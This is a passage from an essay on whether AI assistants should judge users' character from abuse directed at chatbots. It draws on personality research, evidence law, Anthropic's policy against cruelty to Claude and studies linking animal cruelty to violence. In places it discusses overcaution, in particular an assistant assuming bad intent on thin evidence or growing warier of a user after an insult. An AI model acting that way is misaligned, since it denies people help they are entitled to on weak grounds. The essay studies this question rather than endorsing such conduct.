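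Other research slightly favours politeness. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three models and found that neutral and very polite prompts generally beat very rude ones, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested prompts in three languages. Polite prompts improved the average quality of responses by up to 11% and impolite ones made it worse, but not in every language or model. According to Searchable's figures on real conversations, reported by 24 Канал, users who swore had 31% of their complaints resolved by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% for those who didn't. Swearing may not be the cause, because people probably swear more at problems that are harder to fix.

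Rudeness might at least save money, since companies typically pay for the amount of text a model produces. In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, the rude prompt got the shortest answers from three of the four models. However, that prompt also included an instruction not to "give any extra text", which may be why the answers were shorter. A polite version of the same instruction might have worked just as well.

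Being rude probably doesn't help much, if at all. But if a user is rude because he thinks it helps, his rudeness reveals little about his character, even if he is wrong. As late as November 2026, Fortune ran an article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, which notes that most users can no longer get GPT-4o, the model behind the original finding. Someone who reads the headline and starts calling his assistant a gofer is following out-of-date advice.

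Frustration is a much more common motive. In Searchable's data, 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, misunderstood a request or given a wrong or invented answer, according to the Taiwanese news report 葉 (2026), *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*. Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user.

An assistant can often see signs of these motives. A frustrated user swears after a failure and tends to stop once the problem is fixed. Someone who hopes that rudeness will improve the answer asks a question along with the insult. An assistant can therefore rule out many explanations by reading the messages before the insult, and it should not treat every insult as unexplained just because some are.

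Curiosity is harder to recognise. A person who threatens an agent to find out what it will say has no task and no grievance, and to an observer he looks the same as someone who enjoys its pleading. Asking him doesn't settle the question, because someone who enjoys the pleading can also say that he was only testing.

### One act is a small sample

Even if an act reflects something about a person, a single instance might not reveal much, because people's behaviour varies a great deal with their circumstances. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of attempts to predict behaviour from traits. He found that the correlations rarely rose much above 0.3, and that people's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted their behaviour in another.

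The philosopher John Doris took this further in *Lack of Character* (2002). He argued that few people have broad traits such as compassion or honesty, and that their traits are narrower, such as a tendency to be honest with friends about money. He relies partly on a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Among the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. An onlooker might have thought a late student who hurried past was callous, though the student would probably have helped if he had had more time.

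If Doris is right, the man with the spreadsheet may only have a tendency to swear at software when it fails for the third time. Tidio's survey is consistent with this. TechRadar reports that people who curse at a chatbot also thank it, often in the same conversation. An assistant would reach different conclusions about their character depending on whether it judged them by the curse or the thanks.

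Personality psychologists have a good reply to Mischel, which is to look at more than one act. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that behaviour averaged over many days is far more predictable than behaviour on any one of them. A standard formula gives an idea of how much this helps. If single acts on similar occasions have a correlation of *r* with each other, then the average of *k* acts has a correlation with the average of another *k* acts of

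*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

When the correlation between single acts (*r*) is 0.2, one act predicts another poorly, but the average of 20 acts predicts the average of the next 20 with a correlation of about 0.83. An assistant that remembers months of conversations could therefore know a user's habits much better than one that has seen a single outburst.

If a user has been abusive in 20 conversations with a chatbot, that is good evidence that he will be abusive in the next one. It is weaker evidence about how he treats his children, because all 20 conversations were the same kind of situation, and Doris would expect people to be consistent within a situation. Averaging over the conversations reduces noise, but it doesn't add evidence about how he behaves in other situations.

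Doris's argument may also rule out too much. If it shows that we can't learn anything about a user's character from how they treat a chatbot, it should also show that we can't learn anything from how a date treats a waiter or how a man treats his dog. Few people would accept that. They would say that humiliating a waiter for a whole evening reveals a lot about someone, even if one rude remark reveals little, and something similar may be true of how people treat machines.

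### Cruelty that is sustained and needless

Suppose a user spends an hour every evening for a month telling a companion chatbot that he is about to delete it, letting it plead, and then relenting, because he likes the pleading. The excuses that apply to most people don't fit him well. The chatbot hasn't failed at anything, he wants nothing else from it, and nobody is pressuring him. Curiosity might explain the first few evenings, but by the thirtieth he knows roughly what it will say. Searchable's 33% doesn't show that his behavior is ordinary either, because it includes everyone who has sworn at a chatbot even once in a year.

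Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, while still allowing frustration, criticism and testing, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026). The rule governs what users may do, not what their behaviour reveals about them. But it also picks out the cases that are hardest to dismiss as revealing little about character, because "sustained" excludes a single bad day and "needless" excludes testing and frustration over a broken spreadsheet.

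A user who spends his evenings mistreating a chatbot can still say that he knows it is software and that he is playing the villain in a kind of horror story. That isn't absurd, since plenty of gentle people write murderers or play them in games. But a month of this should still make an assistant take the possibility of cruelty more seriously than an insult would, because the most common innocent explanations no longer apply and the remaining one depends entirely on what he believes. If he also tells the chatbot that he hopes it can really feel this, he gives up that defence as well.

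## The view that assistants should answer conduct and leave character alone

Some people think an assistant should respond to what a person is doing and what he says he wants, and not judge what kind of person he is. Even if a man who spends his evenings making a chatbot plead really were cruel, and the assistant could somehow be sure of it, they would want it to do nothing with that knowledge.

An assistant that followed this view would repair the swearing user's spreadsheet and help the engineer plan her next shove. It would tell the man who kicks delivery robots how much sedative a large dog can safely take, with the same cautions it gives everyone. It would refuse to write threats for the would-be tormentor because of their purpose. But if he then asked for help with a message to his ex-girlfriend, it would judge the message by its wording and by whatever he had said about her.

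### Reasons to hold back

One reason for this view is that an assistant's job is to help the person using it. A good librarian looks for a rude reader's book as quickly as anyone else's. People now take their tax returns and medical worries to assistants, and the help would be less useful if it got worse whenever the assistant thought badly of them. An assistant can still refuse to help someone who plans to do harm. A pharmacist who serves customers she can't stand will turn away a man who says he wants to poison his neighbour, and she can do that without judging his character.

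Sometimes an assistant's job is to judge people, as when an employer uses it to screen applicants. Anthropic allows this only if a qualified person reviews the assistant's recommendation and the applicants know that AI contributed to it. Nobody reviews the assistant's judgment of the man with the broken spreadsheet, and he probably doesn't know that it might be judging him.

The user hasn't agreed to be assessed either. Anthropic bans using Claude to rate people's trustworthiness, except in checks they have accepted, such as fraud screening on a bank account, and asking for help with a spreadsheet is hardly acceptance. Waiters also form opinions of diners without their consent, but a diner can see the waiter scowl and apologise, and the waiter will probably soon forget him. A user can't see an assistant's opinion of him, and an assistant with a memory could keep it for years. Data protection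 law restricts some of this, but the objection would apply even in a country without such a law.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder call this doxastic wronging. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), they describe a man with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. At a reception he resists the wine, but another guest spills some on his sleeve. When he gets home, his wife smells it, and he can see in her eyes that she thinks he has relapsed. She has said nothing, and her evidence is quite good, yet he could reasonably feel that she owes him an apology.

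Basu and Schroeder argue that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence justifies it, an idea philosophers call moral encroachment. They don't conclude that the wife should ignore what she smells, but that she needs more evidence to believe that her husband has relapsed than to believe that he walked home in the rain. The belief that a user is cruel is also insulting, so if Basu and Schroeder are right, an assistant would need much more than a few lines of text to justify it.

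The argument is weaker for assistants than for spouses. The wife's suspicion hurts her husband partly because she is married to him and owes him some trust. Basu thinks we owe something similar to strangers, and her examples include a waiter who relies on statistics to predict that a black diner will tip badly. But that diner did nothing to invite the prediction, whereas the robot kicker chose to kick robots and boasted about it. It is also unclear whether an assistant has beliefs in the relevant sense. If it doesn't, the complaint would have to be against the company that built it to keep such opinions.

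Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out concluding that the user is cruel. An assistant could still think cruelty slightly more likely than before and take slightly more care. People who want assistants to ignore character altogether therefore need another argument, and there is one in the law of evidence.

### What courts do with past acts

American courts often refuse to hear relevant information about a person's character. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using someone's past acts to show that he has a certain character and therefore probably acted that way again. If a man is on trial for starting a bar fight, the prosecutor can't bring up two earlier fights to suggest that he is violent by nature and so probably started this one too. Lawyers call this kind of inference propensity reasoning.

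In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that a defendant's record can be relevant, but courts exclude it because it tends to "weigh too much with the jury", which may then convict him for the kind of man he is. Similarly, kicking robots for fun might be a real sign of cruelty, but an assistant might still do better to disregard it if it would otherwise give it too much weight. An assistant is also an interested party when it judges someone who has just insulted it.

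The rule allows evidence of past acts for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent, a plan or the absence of an accident. Suppose a man accused of wrecking a delivery robot says he stumbled into it. The prosecutor could probably show that he had kicked five others that month, because this makes an accident less likely. The jury can use that evidence to decide whether he meant to hit the robot without deciding whether he is cruel.

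There are other exceptions. If a defendant calls witnesses to his good character, the prosecutor may rebut them. Separate rules let courts admit evidence of a defendant's earlier sexual offences when he is on trial for a similar one.

Critics have long complained that courts allow propensity reasoning by labeling it evidence of intent or identity. A federal appeals court tried to stop this in *United States v. Gomez* (2014). Police had recorded a cocaine dealer on the telephone, and Gomez said the voice was his brother-in-law's. To show that it was Gomez, prosecutors told the jury that officers had later found a small amount of cocaine in his bedroom. The court held that admitting this evidence was a mistake, though a harmless one. The cocaine suggested that Gomez was the dealer only if the jury assumed that a man involved with cocaine once would be involved with it again. The court said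 judges must ask exactly how a past act is relevant, and whether the reasoning depends on an inference about the person's character.

An assistant could use the same test. If the would-be tormentor asks it to make the message to his ex-girlfriend sound like the threats he wanted for the agent, the earlier request shows what he means by the new one. If he only wants to arrange a time to collect his books, the earlier request matters only if we assume that a man who torments software probably torments women too. On the conduct view, the assistant should use the earlier request in the first case and disregard it in the second.

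The parallel with the courts is imperfect because a trial determines what someone did on one past occasion, while an assistant decides whether to help with something that hasn't happened yet. Courts do consider a person's record and how dangerous he seems when they look ahead, as in decisions about bail or sentencing, and an assistant's decision is arguably closer to those. But a defendant at a bail hearing knows what the judge has heard and can respond to it, while a user can't respond if he doesn't know that his assistant has become warier of him.

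A judge can keep a jury from hearing about the earlier fights, but an assistant has already read the boast about the robots by the time it could decide to disregard it. The assistant can still leave the boast out of its memory, so that it doesn't influence an unrelated conversation next month.

### Ending the chat

Since August 2025, Anthropic has let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users, a response that fits the conduct view well. Jackson (2025), in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*, called this one of the strongest safety interventions in the chatbot industry, but it has little effect on the user. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, Claude ends a chat only as a last resort, after repeatedly refusing and trying to change the subject, and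 the user can start a new one straight away.

Claude's one firm exception is that it won't end a conversation if the user seems at risk of harming himself or somebody else, according to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. So even a response as simple as ending a chat requires Claude to form some idea of the user's state of mind, though here the idea works in his favour. Anthropic said that the vast majority of users would never see Claude end a chat, but Goa points out that nobody can check this because the company has published no figures.

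Anthropic's stated reasons concerned Claude, not its users. *Anthropic says some Claude models can now end ‘harmful or abusive’ conversations* quotes the company as "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, and as looking for "low-cost interventions" in case it does. In tests before the launch, Claude Opus 4 showed something resembling distress when people pushed it into abusive exchanges, and it tended to end them when it could. Anthropic did not say that Claude suffers, and its reasoning does not assume that an abusive user is a bad person.

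Anthropic announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, that its rules for users would ban sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. The ban took effect in November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic has said that the ban applies only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It exempts dark creative themes, frustration and testing.

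The clause is the last item in a section on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, which also forbids bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. Anthropic still enforces the clause mainly by ending the conversation, both on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming agent. But the policy also allows the company to warn anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or close their account. Tech Times UK notes that Anthropic has not confirmed whether people who are repeatedly cruel to Claude could lose their accounts.

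If Claude ends a chat in which a user was tormenting it, the user loses only that chat. If Anthropic closes his account, he also loses help with his spreadsheets and his tax return. A company can close an account because of what someone did without judging his character, just as a pub can bar a man for fighting without deciding that he is violent by nature. But a ban affects everything the user might do with the assistant later, so the company should be much surer of its facts before imposing one.

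### Who the rule is for

Most of the criticism concerns whether Claude deserves protection. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster. Critics quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) warn that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had human feelings.

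Goa reports a more specific objection from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Suleyman argues that this teaches Claude to behave as though the uncertainty were real. He calls the reasoning circular. If he is right, Claude's apparent distress at abuse is poor evidence that abuse harms it.

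SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's rule might protect the machine, the person being cruel to it, and everybody else, including future models that learn from records of how people treated Claude. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* mentions a related theory that Anthropic wants better training data. Jackson Stakeman of the AI services firm Sparq told the news agency AFP that AI systems reflect what people put into them, and that this is reason enough for the rule.

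If the rule protects Claude or its successors, Anthropic can enforce it without judging the user's character, because abuse would do the same damage whoever it came from. That is less obvious if the rule protects the user from himself, a case Harkness (2026) sets out in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* and which rests on Kant's worry about corruption. Such a rule would be concerned with what the user's character might become, but it would still give Claude no reason to suspect him of anything.

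### What the companies say about intent

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to think and behave, takes a position close to the conduct view. It lists "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" among the faults of an overcautious assistant. It says Claude should help a user who asks how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not one who asks how to reset the password to his grandmother's account so that he can steal her money. The constitution gives "clear ill intent" as a reason to refuse something Claude would otherwise do, and the second user states his intent in the request.

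Claude usually can't check who it is talking to, so the constitution suggests imagining "the full range of people plausibly sending a message in a given context". Claude then chooses the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests could do so much harm that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others could do so little that it can grant them even if most senders have bad intentions.

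This method has Claude choose a response to a message rather than to a person, but whether that leaves character out largely depends on what counts as context. Nearly everyone who asks how much sedative a large dog can take has a dog that is afraid of fireworks or the car. Far fewer people ask just after boasting that they kick robots for fun, and they may be worse people on the whole. If Claude counts the boast as context, it is again judging people by how they treat machines. To follow the conduct view, it would have to count only what bears on the person's purpose in asking.

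OpenAI's Model Spec is the corresponding document for ChatGPT. Its first edition, published in May 2024, told models to "assume best intentions" and used shoplifting as an example. The model refuses a user who asks for shoplifting tips but answers a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the same answer. In a harder case, a user asks for shoplifting tips, is refused, and then says that he owns a shop and wants to know what to look out for. The first edition allowed the model to refuse again.

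That second refusal passes the test from the *Gomez* case, even though it looks like holding a grudge. The user said a minute ago what he wanted the information for, and his new explanation is hard to believe. The refusal doesn't require a judgment that he is dishonest in general, and the model could help him with his tax return straight afterwards. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. That makes working out what a user wants even more central to the model's job, but it is a different task from judging his character.

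### Purpose without character

Anthropic's rule is awkward for the conduct view. Cruelty breaks the rule only if it has no discernible purpose, so somebody has to look for a purpose and fail to find one. The conduct alone can't show whether it has one, because a researcher measuring how threats affect accuracy and a man who enjoys making Claude plead might send exactly the same message.

A project called the AI Torture Chamber, which went viral in late September 2026, shows how hard it can be to judge someone's purpose. Its software takes a pattern of numbers from research on how language models represent pain and adds it to the inner workings of a small model while the model writes. At six times the baseline dose, a model made by Alibaba produced the sentence "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." According to SmarterArticles, the project's stated aim is to put models into strongly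 negative and positive states and measure what they say and do. That is a recognisable research purpose, but the name suggests that someone was also doing it for fun. Anthropic's rule covers only its own models. If someone did this to Claude, the exemption for testing might apply, and reasonable people would disagree about whether it should.

So an assistant can't respond sensibly to conduct without some view of what the person is trying to do. But an intention is what someone means to bring about by a particular act, while a trait is how he tends to behave in many different situations. Courts often rely on this distinction. To convict a man of murder, a jury normally has to decide what he intended when he pulled the trigger, but not whether he is cruel. A person's intention may not match his character, since gentle people sometimes mean to hurt someone and cruel people mean no harm most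 of the time.

The distinction also matters in practice. Evidence of what a user intends is often in the conversation, and if it isn't, the assistant can ask him. He might lie, but he at least has a chance to explain. A judgement about his intention also lapses when he moves on to something else, so a mistake about it does limited damage. A judgement that he is cruel could affect every later request, and it would be hard for him to disprove.

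"No discernible purpose" is also a fairly easy test to apply. Claude only has to notice that the user keeps sending abuse, that it serves no visible task, and that he carries on after Claude has tried to change the subject. It doesn't have to establish that he enjoys its distress. Some people with a harmless purpose will fail this test, such as a curious user who never explains himself. He will lose a chat, but he can open another and say what he is doing. Because such a mistake does little harm, a rough test is good enough for ending a chat, though not for closing his account.

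The distinction between intention and trait is hardest to maintain when someone keeps doing the same thing. A user who has made a chatbot plead every evening for a month has shown more than an intention. The legal category of habit is useful here. Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows evidence of a habit, meaning a regular response to a specific kind of situation, such as always taking the same stairs two at a time. An assistant can act on a habit of tormenting chatbots, for example by ending the next conversation sooner, while leaving open how the user treats people.

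The dog sedative remains the hardest case, because the robot kicker hasn't said why he wants to know. An assistant that follows the conduct view will answer him as it answers everyone, and if he means to harm a dog, the answer may help him. Defenders of the view can reply that the assistant should include the same cautions in its answer to everyone, saying that the dose depends on the dog's weight and health and that a vet should set it. It can also refuse everyone the requests that would be dangerous in almost anybody's hands.

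That reply doesn't cover requests that are harmless from nearly everyone but harmful from a few. With such requests, an assistant that ignores what someone has said about kicking robots will sometimes help a person whom a more suspicious assistant would have stopped. How often depends on how well cruelty to things that aren't human predicts cruelty to people and animals, and researchers have studied this for much longer with animals than with robots.

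## Does cruelty to animals predict cruelty to people?

The animal link is the claim that people who are cruel to animals are more likely to be violent to people. Some vets, police officers and social workers already act on it, and it is by far the best-studied example of judging people by how they treat non-humans. The link seems to be real but modest, and cruelty to animals may predict rule-breaking in general as much as it predicts violence.

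### The Macdonald triad

In 1963 John Macdonald, a psychiatrist in Denver, compared 48 psychotic and 52 non-psychotic patients who had threatened to kill somebody, as Knight and Watson recount in *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman* (2017). He noticed that bed-wetting, fire-setting and cruelty to animals had often occurred together in the childhoods of the most sadistic patients. The FBI adopted this "triad" as a warning sign of violence, and crime fiction made it famous.

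Macdonald's comparison was never a good basis for prediction. All 100 patients had threatened to kill someone, so he had no ordinary people to compare them with, and most people who make such threats never carry them out. In a controlled study published in 1968, he failed to show that violent psychiatric patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have abused animals.

Later reviewers have mostly been sceptical too. Patterson-Kane and Piper (2009), in *Animal Abuse as a Sentinel for Human Violence*, call the evidence for the triad ambiguous at best and note that researchers have largely stopped using it. About a decade later, Charlotte Parfitt and Emma Alleyne reviewed the research and found that any one of the three habits could precede violence, but that all three rarely occurred together beforehand. They thought the habits were better signs of a troubled home than of later violence.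 Mota-Rojas, Monsalve and colleagues (2022), in *Animal Abuse as an Indicator of Domestic Violence*, still list the triad among the warning signs that professionals should recognise.

### Animal abusers and their neighbours

The violence graduation hypothesis is the idea that hurting animals is practice for hurting people. If that's right, cruelty to animals should usually come before violence against people, and it should predict violent crime better than it predicts theft.

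In a 1999 study, Arnold Arluke and colleagues looked up the criminal records of 153 people whom the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (MSPCA) had prosecuted for violence towards animals. They compared each person with a neighbour of the same sex and about the same age. Of the animal abusers, 70% had committed other crimes, compared with 22% of the neighbours. According to the MSPCA's *About the Link*, the abusers were five times as likely to have been violent to people, four times as likely to have committed property crimes and three times as likely to have been drunk or disorderly.

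These are large differences, and comparing neighbours rules out some other explanations, such as living in a rough area. But the authorities had already caught all of these abusers, and most people who hurt an animal are never caught. Even among these abusers, most had no record of violence to people. Animal People's *Animal /child abuse* (1997), an early news report of the research, put the share with such a record at 38%.

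The same report said the cruelty to animals usually came first. According to Patterson-Kane and Piper, the paper published two years later found no consistent order. That paper deserves more trust than the earlier report, which was a news item about preliminary results. It also found no special connection with violence, which fits the similar ratios for violent and property crime. Some campaigners have also dropped the idea that abusers always start with animals and move on to people. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Animal Cruelty’s Link to Other Forms of Violence* (2024) says most research suggests that cruelty to animals is one of several kinds of antisocial behaviour that people may engage in at the same time or at different points in their lives.

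In 2013 the psychologist Glenn Walters pooled earlier studies to find out whether cruelty to animals predicts violence in particular or offending in general. Across 14 studies, violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. But the two groups may have differed in many other ways that the studies didn't control for, so this result doesn't establish the graduation hypothesis. Walters therefore pooled five other studies, in which cruelty to animals was linked as strongly to non-violent offending as to violent offending, at least in male or mixed samples. If this finding is right, an assistant that hears a man boast of hurting cats has about as much reason to suspect him of burglary as of assault.

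Police records suggest that intentional cruelty to animals is accompanied by violence against people more often than neglect is. *Understanding the differences between intentional animal cruelty and neglect* (Addington, 2022) analysed more than 8,700 animal cruelty offences in FBI data. About one in five incidents of intentional cruelty involved another crime, and almost 40% of those additional crimes were violence against people, or roughly 8 violent incidents in every 100. Only 3% of neglect cases involved any other crime. These figures cover only crimes recorded in the same incident, so they leave out whatever the same people did on other days. In Chicago, where most of the animal charges were for abuse or neglect, violent crimes were among the least common accompanying charges, according to Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics*.

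### A likelihood ratio of 27

*Adulthood animal abuse among men arrested for domestic violence* (Febres, Brasfield and colleagues, 2014) found that 41% of the men studied had abused an animal at least once since turning 18, and put the rate among men in general at 1.5%. Dividing 41 by 1.5 gives a likelihood ratio of about 27, which would make animal abuse a strong sign of domestic violence.

However, the two groups aren't strictly comparable, for several reasons:

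- **The questions differed.** The arrested men answered a questionnaire about abusing animals. The largest American survey of the general population, in which 1.8% of 43,000 adults admitted cruelty to an animal, asked about it once in a long interview about drinking and mental health. People usually remember and admit more when someone asks about particular acts.
- **The men differed in other ways.** Once the researchers took account of drinking and general antisocial tendencies, they found only a trend towards a link between abusing animals and physically abusing a partner, too weak to rule out chance.
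- **The ratio depends heavily on a tiny number.** If the true rate among men in general were 3%, the ratio would fall to about 14.

Other researchers have found far higher rates among ordinary people. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* (Reese, Vertalka and Richard, 2020) mentions a survey in which 55% of college students had intentionally harmed or killed at least one animal. If the definition and rate from the student survey applied to everyone, the arrested men would seem less cruel to animals than average, which is hard to believe. The surveys were probably counting different things.

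A comparison of women gives a more believable ratio of about 4. Reese and colleagues report that 53% of women whose partners had abused them described cruelty to pets, compared with 13% of other women. In an Australian comparison that Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe, the figures were 53% and 0%. A larger group of women in peaceful relationships would surely have included a few who had seen a partner hurt a pet, so the true ratio there is high but can't be calculated from these figures.

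Even a ratio of 4 is less useful to an assistant than it looks, because many of these men hurt the pet to hurt their partner. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* (McDonald, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) describes cruelty to pets as a way of controlling and punishing a family. A man who breaks the dog's leg so that his wife will be afraid to leave is already being violent to her, so his treatment of the dog isn't separate evidence of how he treats people. We may also learn little from the figures about a man who hurts animals when nobody else is there.

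### Better comparisons and a smaller difference

Patterson-Kane and Piper examined how much of the link remains when researchers use the same methods to study violent people and everyone else. They first pooled the men from all the usable studies. Of 1,536 violent men, 36% had abused an animal at least once, compared with 37% of 1,576 ordinary or non-violent men. These totals don't rule out a link, because the rates among the ordinary men ranged from 4% to 72% across studies, and few of the studies had matched their groups.

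They then pooled ten studies that each compared a violent group with a similar non-violent one. In these studies, 25% of the violent people had abused an animal, compared with 14% of the others. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the likelihood ratio is only about 1.8, and three quarters of the violent people had no known history of animal abuse.

Patterson-Kane and Piper ran a similar analysis comparing men and women. About 37% of the males and 15% of the females had abused an animal, a ratio of about 2.5. On these figures, having abused an animal is a stronger indicator of being male than of being violent.

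The link may be stronger for people who hurt animals repeatedly. In the 1980s Felthous and Kellert reported that 25% of aggressive criminals had abused animals five or more times in childhood, compared with about 6% of non-aggressive criminals and none of the men without criminal records. But when Patterson-Kane and Piper counted everyone in this research who had abused an animal even once, the pattern reversed, with 31% for the aggressive criminals, 48% for the non-aggressive ones and 72% for the men without records. Only repeated abuse seemed to be a useful sign of aggression. However, the groups were small, and the 25% was only eight men, all describing their own childhoods.

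*Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen, 2024) is the newest large general-population study relevant to this question. It analysed survey answers from 5,674 Finnish pupils, mostly aged 15 or 16, of whom 5% said they had deliberately hurt an animal. More than half of these pupils had done it only once or twice, but almost a quarter had done it more than six times. The most common victims were fish, lizards and frogs, even though the researchers excluded hunting and insects.

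Hurting an animal correlated at 0.23 with both violent offending and bullying, and at 0.25 with property offences such as shoplifting and vandalism. When Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen accounted for all of these at once, along with family background and other influences, bullying and property offences were still associated with hurting animals, but violent offending wasn't. They suggest that hurting animals resembles bullying, since both involve picking on someone weaker.

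An assistant rarely knows whether a user shoplifted or bullied people at school, so the simple correlations are a better guide to what it could learn. They suggest that a pupil who has hurt an animal is somewhat more likely to be violent, and also to shoplift. What pupils said about cruelty was nearly as informative as what they had done. Saying that hurting animals is fun, or that they deserve it, correlated at 0.20 with violent offending.

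The Finnish survey questioned the pupils only once, so it can't show what they will do as adults. Some studies have followed children over time. The Veterinarian's *Human violence and animal cruelty* cites one in which children who were cruel to animals were more than twice as likely to be reported for violent crime in their teens. That difference is real, though not large, and the finding doesn't show what caused it.

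### Escalation, disposition or a violent home

According to the escalation theory, hurting animals makes people more willing to hurt humans because they get used to the sight of suffering and learn that they can cause it without being punished. This is close to Kant's claim that cruelty hardens people. If the theory is right, children should usually hurt animals before they hurt people, but the evidence for that is poor. Gullone (2011), in *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework*, cites research on children with serious behaviour problems in which the typical age was 6 for a first fight, 6½ for first hurting an animal, and 7 for first bullying someone. These ages are too close together to suggest that the children progressed from hurting animals to hurting people.

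Gullone prefers to explain the link by a shared antisocial disposition. People who lie, steal or fight tend to do more than one of these, and she argues that it would be surprising if cruelty to animals were an exception. On this theory, a man's cruelty to animals is evidence about his character even if it has never made him worse. The findings of Walters and of the Finnish survey fit this theory well, because a general disposition to break rules would lead to theft as much as to violence.

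But one disposition probably doesn't explain everything. *Factors that distinguish aggression toward animals from other antisocial behaviors* compared people who had abused animals with people who had committed other offences, and found that low empathy for animals was one of the differences. People can also be kind to one animal and cruel to another. Some young people in Britain told researchers that they hated and hurt cats, but would kill anyone who harmed their dog.

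A violent home could cause both kinds of cruelty, which would explain the link without either theory. Children who grow up with violence may copy it, take out their anger on the only creature in the house weaker than they are, or hurt an animal because an adult makes them. In Felthous and Kellert's research, 75% of the aggressive criminals said they had suffered repeated and excessive abuse as children, compared with 31% of the non-aggressive criminals and 10% of the non-criminals. In the Australian comparison, 29% of the women with violent partners said their children had abused animals, compared with 1% of the other women.

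McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern among 1,072 American adults, 28% of whom had seen or heard someone in their childhood home deliberately hurt a pet. The researchers sorted people by their experiences and found three groups: those with little adversity, those who had experienced violence or abuse between people, and those who had experienced both that and cruelty to animals. No group had grown up with cruelty to animals alone. The study asked what people had witnessed rather than what they had done, but it supports the idea that the two kinds of violence often occur in the same home.

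The cause may also lie partly outside the home. In Detroit, Reese and colleagues found more police reports of animal cruelty in areas with more blight and more murders. Because this finding is about neighbourhoods, we can't use it to tell which residents are violent.

An assistant's response should depend on which explanation applies. If a 12-year-old tells it that he has been hurting the family cat, the escalation theory suggests that someone should stop him before he gets worse. The violent home theory suggests that he may be a victim himself, and that the assistant should find out whether he is safe. On that theory, treating him as dangerous would be wrong, even though his behaviour would still be linked to violence.

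### Critics and replies

In 2004 the criminologist Piers Beirne reviewed the evidence that people progress from abusing animals to violence against humans, and found it weak. Researchers had relied too much on prisoners' memories of childhood and had rarely followed children as they grew up. He also complained that they paid little attention to violence that society accepts, such as the killing in slaughterhouses, which should matter at least as much as a child's cruelty if hurting animals makes people violent.

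Patterson-Kane and Piper point out that most researchers count harm to animals as abuse only if it is socially unacceptable. Shooting a possum in a driveway may therefore count as abuse, while shooting one in the woods next door counts as hunting, even if the possums suffer equally. One study they cite found no difference in empathy between hunters and other people. Some of the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people may therefore reflect a willingness to do what other people condemn, and have little to do with indifference to suffering.

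They also object to the way campaigners repeatedly cite the same five or six American killers, usually including Jeffrey Dahmer, who dissected animals before he began killing people. Even if every serial killer had tortured animals, almost everyone who has tortured an animal could still be harmless to people. Most of the research has a milder form of this weakness, because researchers start with violent people and ask whether they were cruel to animals. An assistant would start with the cruelty to animals and have to guess whether the person is violent toward people.

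Patterson-Kane and Piper worry about the consequences of such guesses. In Britain, a self-help group told them that animal inspectors sometimes took away a family's pets in the morning and social workers came for the children in the afternoon. The story is second-hand, but they had also found a draft agreement under which inspectors would report concerns about children based on how a family treated its animals. In VIN's *The Link*, a page for vets, Patterson-Kane later wrote that animal abuse is no more closely related to abuse of people than property crime, self-harm or poverty is.

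Gullone's theory answers part of this criticism. If cruelty to animals is one kind of antisocial behaviour, it can be a warning sign without having a special connection with violence. Police already consider a man's burglaries when they assess how dangerous he is, and she thinks they should take his cruelty to animals as seriously. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the link is worthless, but it implies that cruelty to animals isn't an unusually good guide to violence.

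Other supporters have become more careful about what they claim. In *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2020) call violence towards animals a strong predictor of violence towards people, but warn professionals not to assume that one always accompanies the other. They advise vets who suspect abuse not to confront the owner, but to try to admit the animal for observation, check its records and ask colleagues whether the owner's story has changed. Even a weak sign can be useful here, because it prompts the vet to look for better evidence. But when a user boasts to an AI assistant about hurting a cat, the assistant usually has no way to learn more except from what the user says next.

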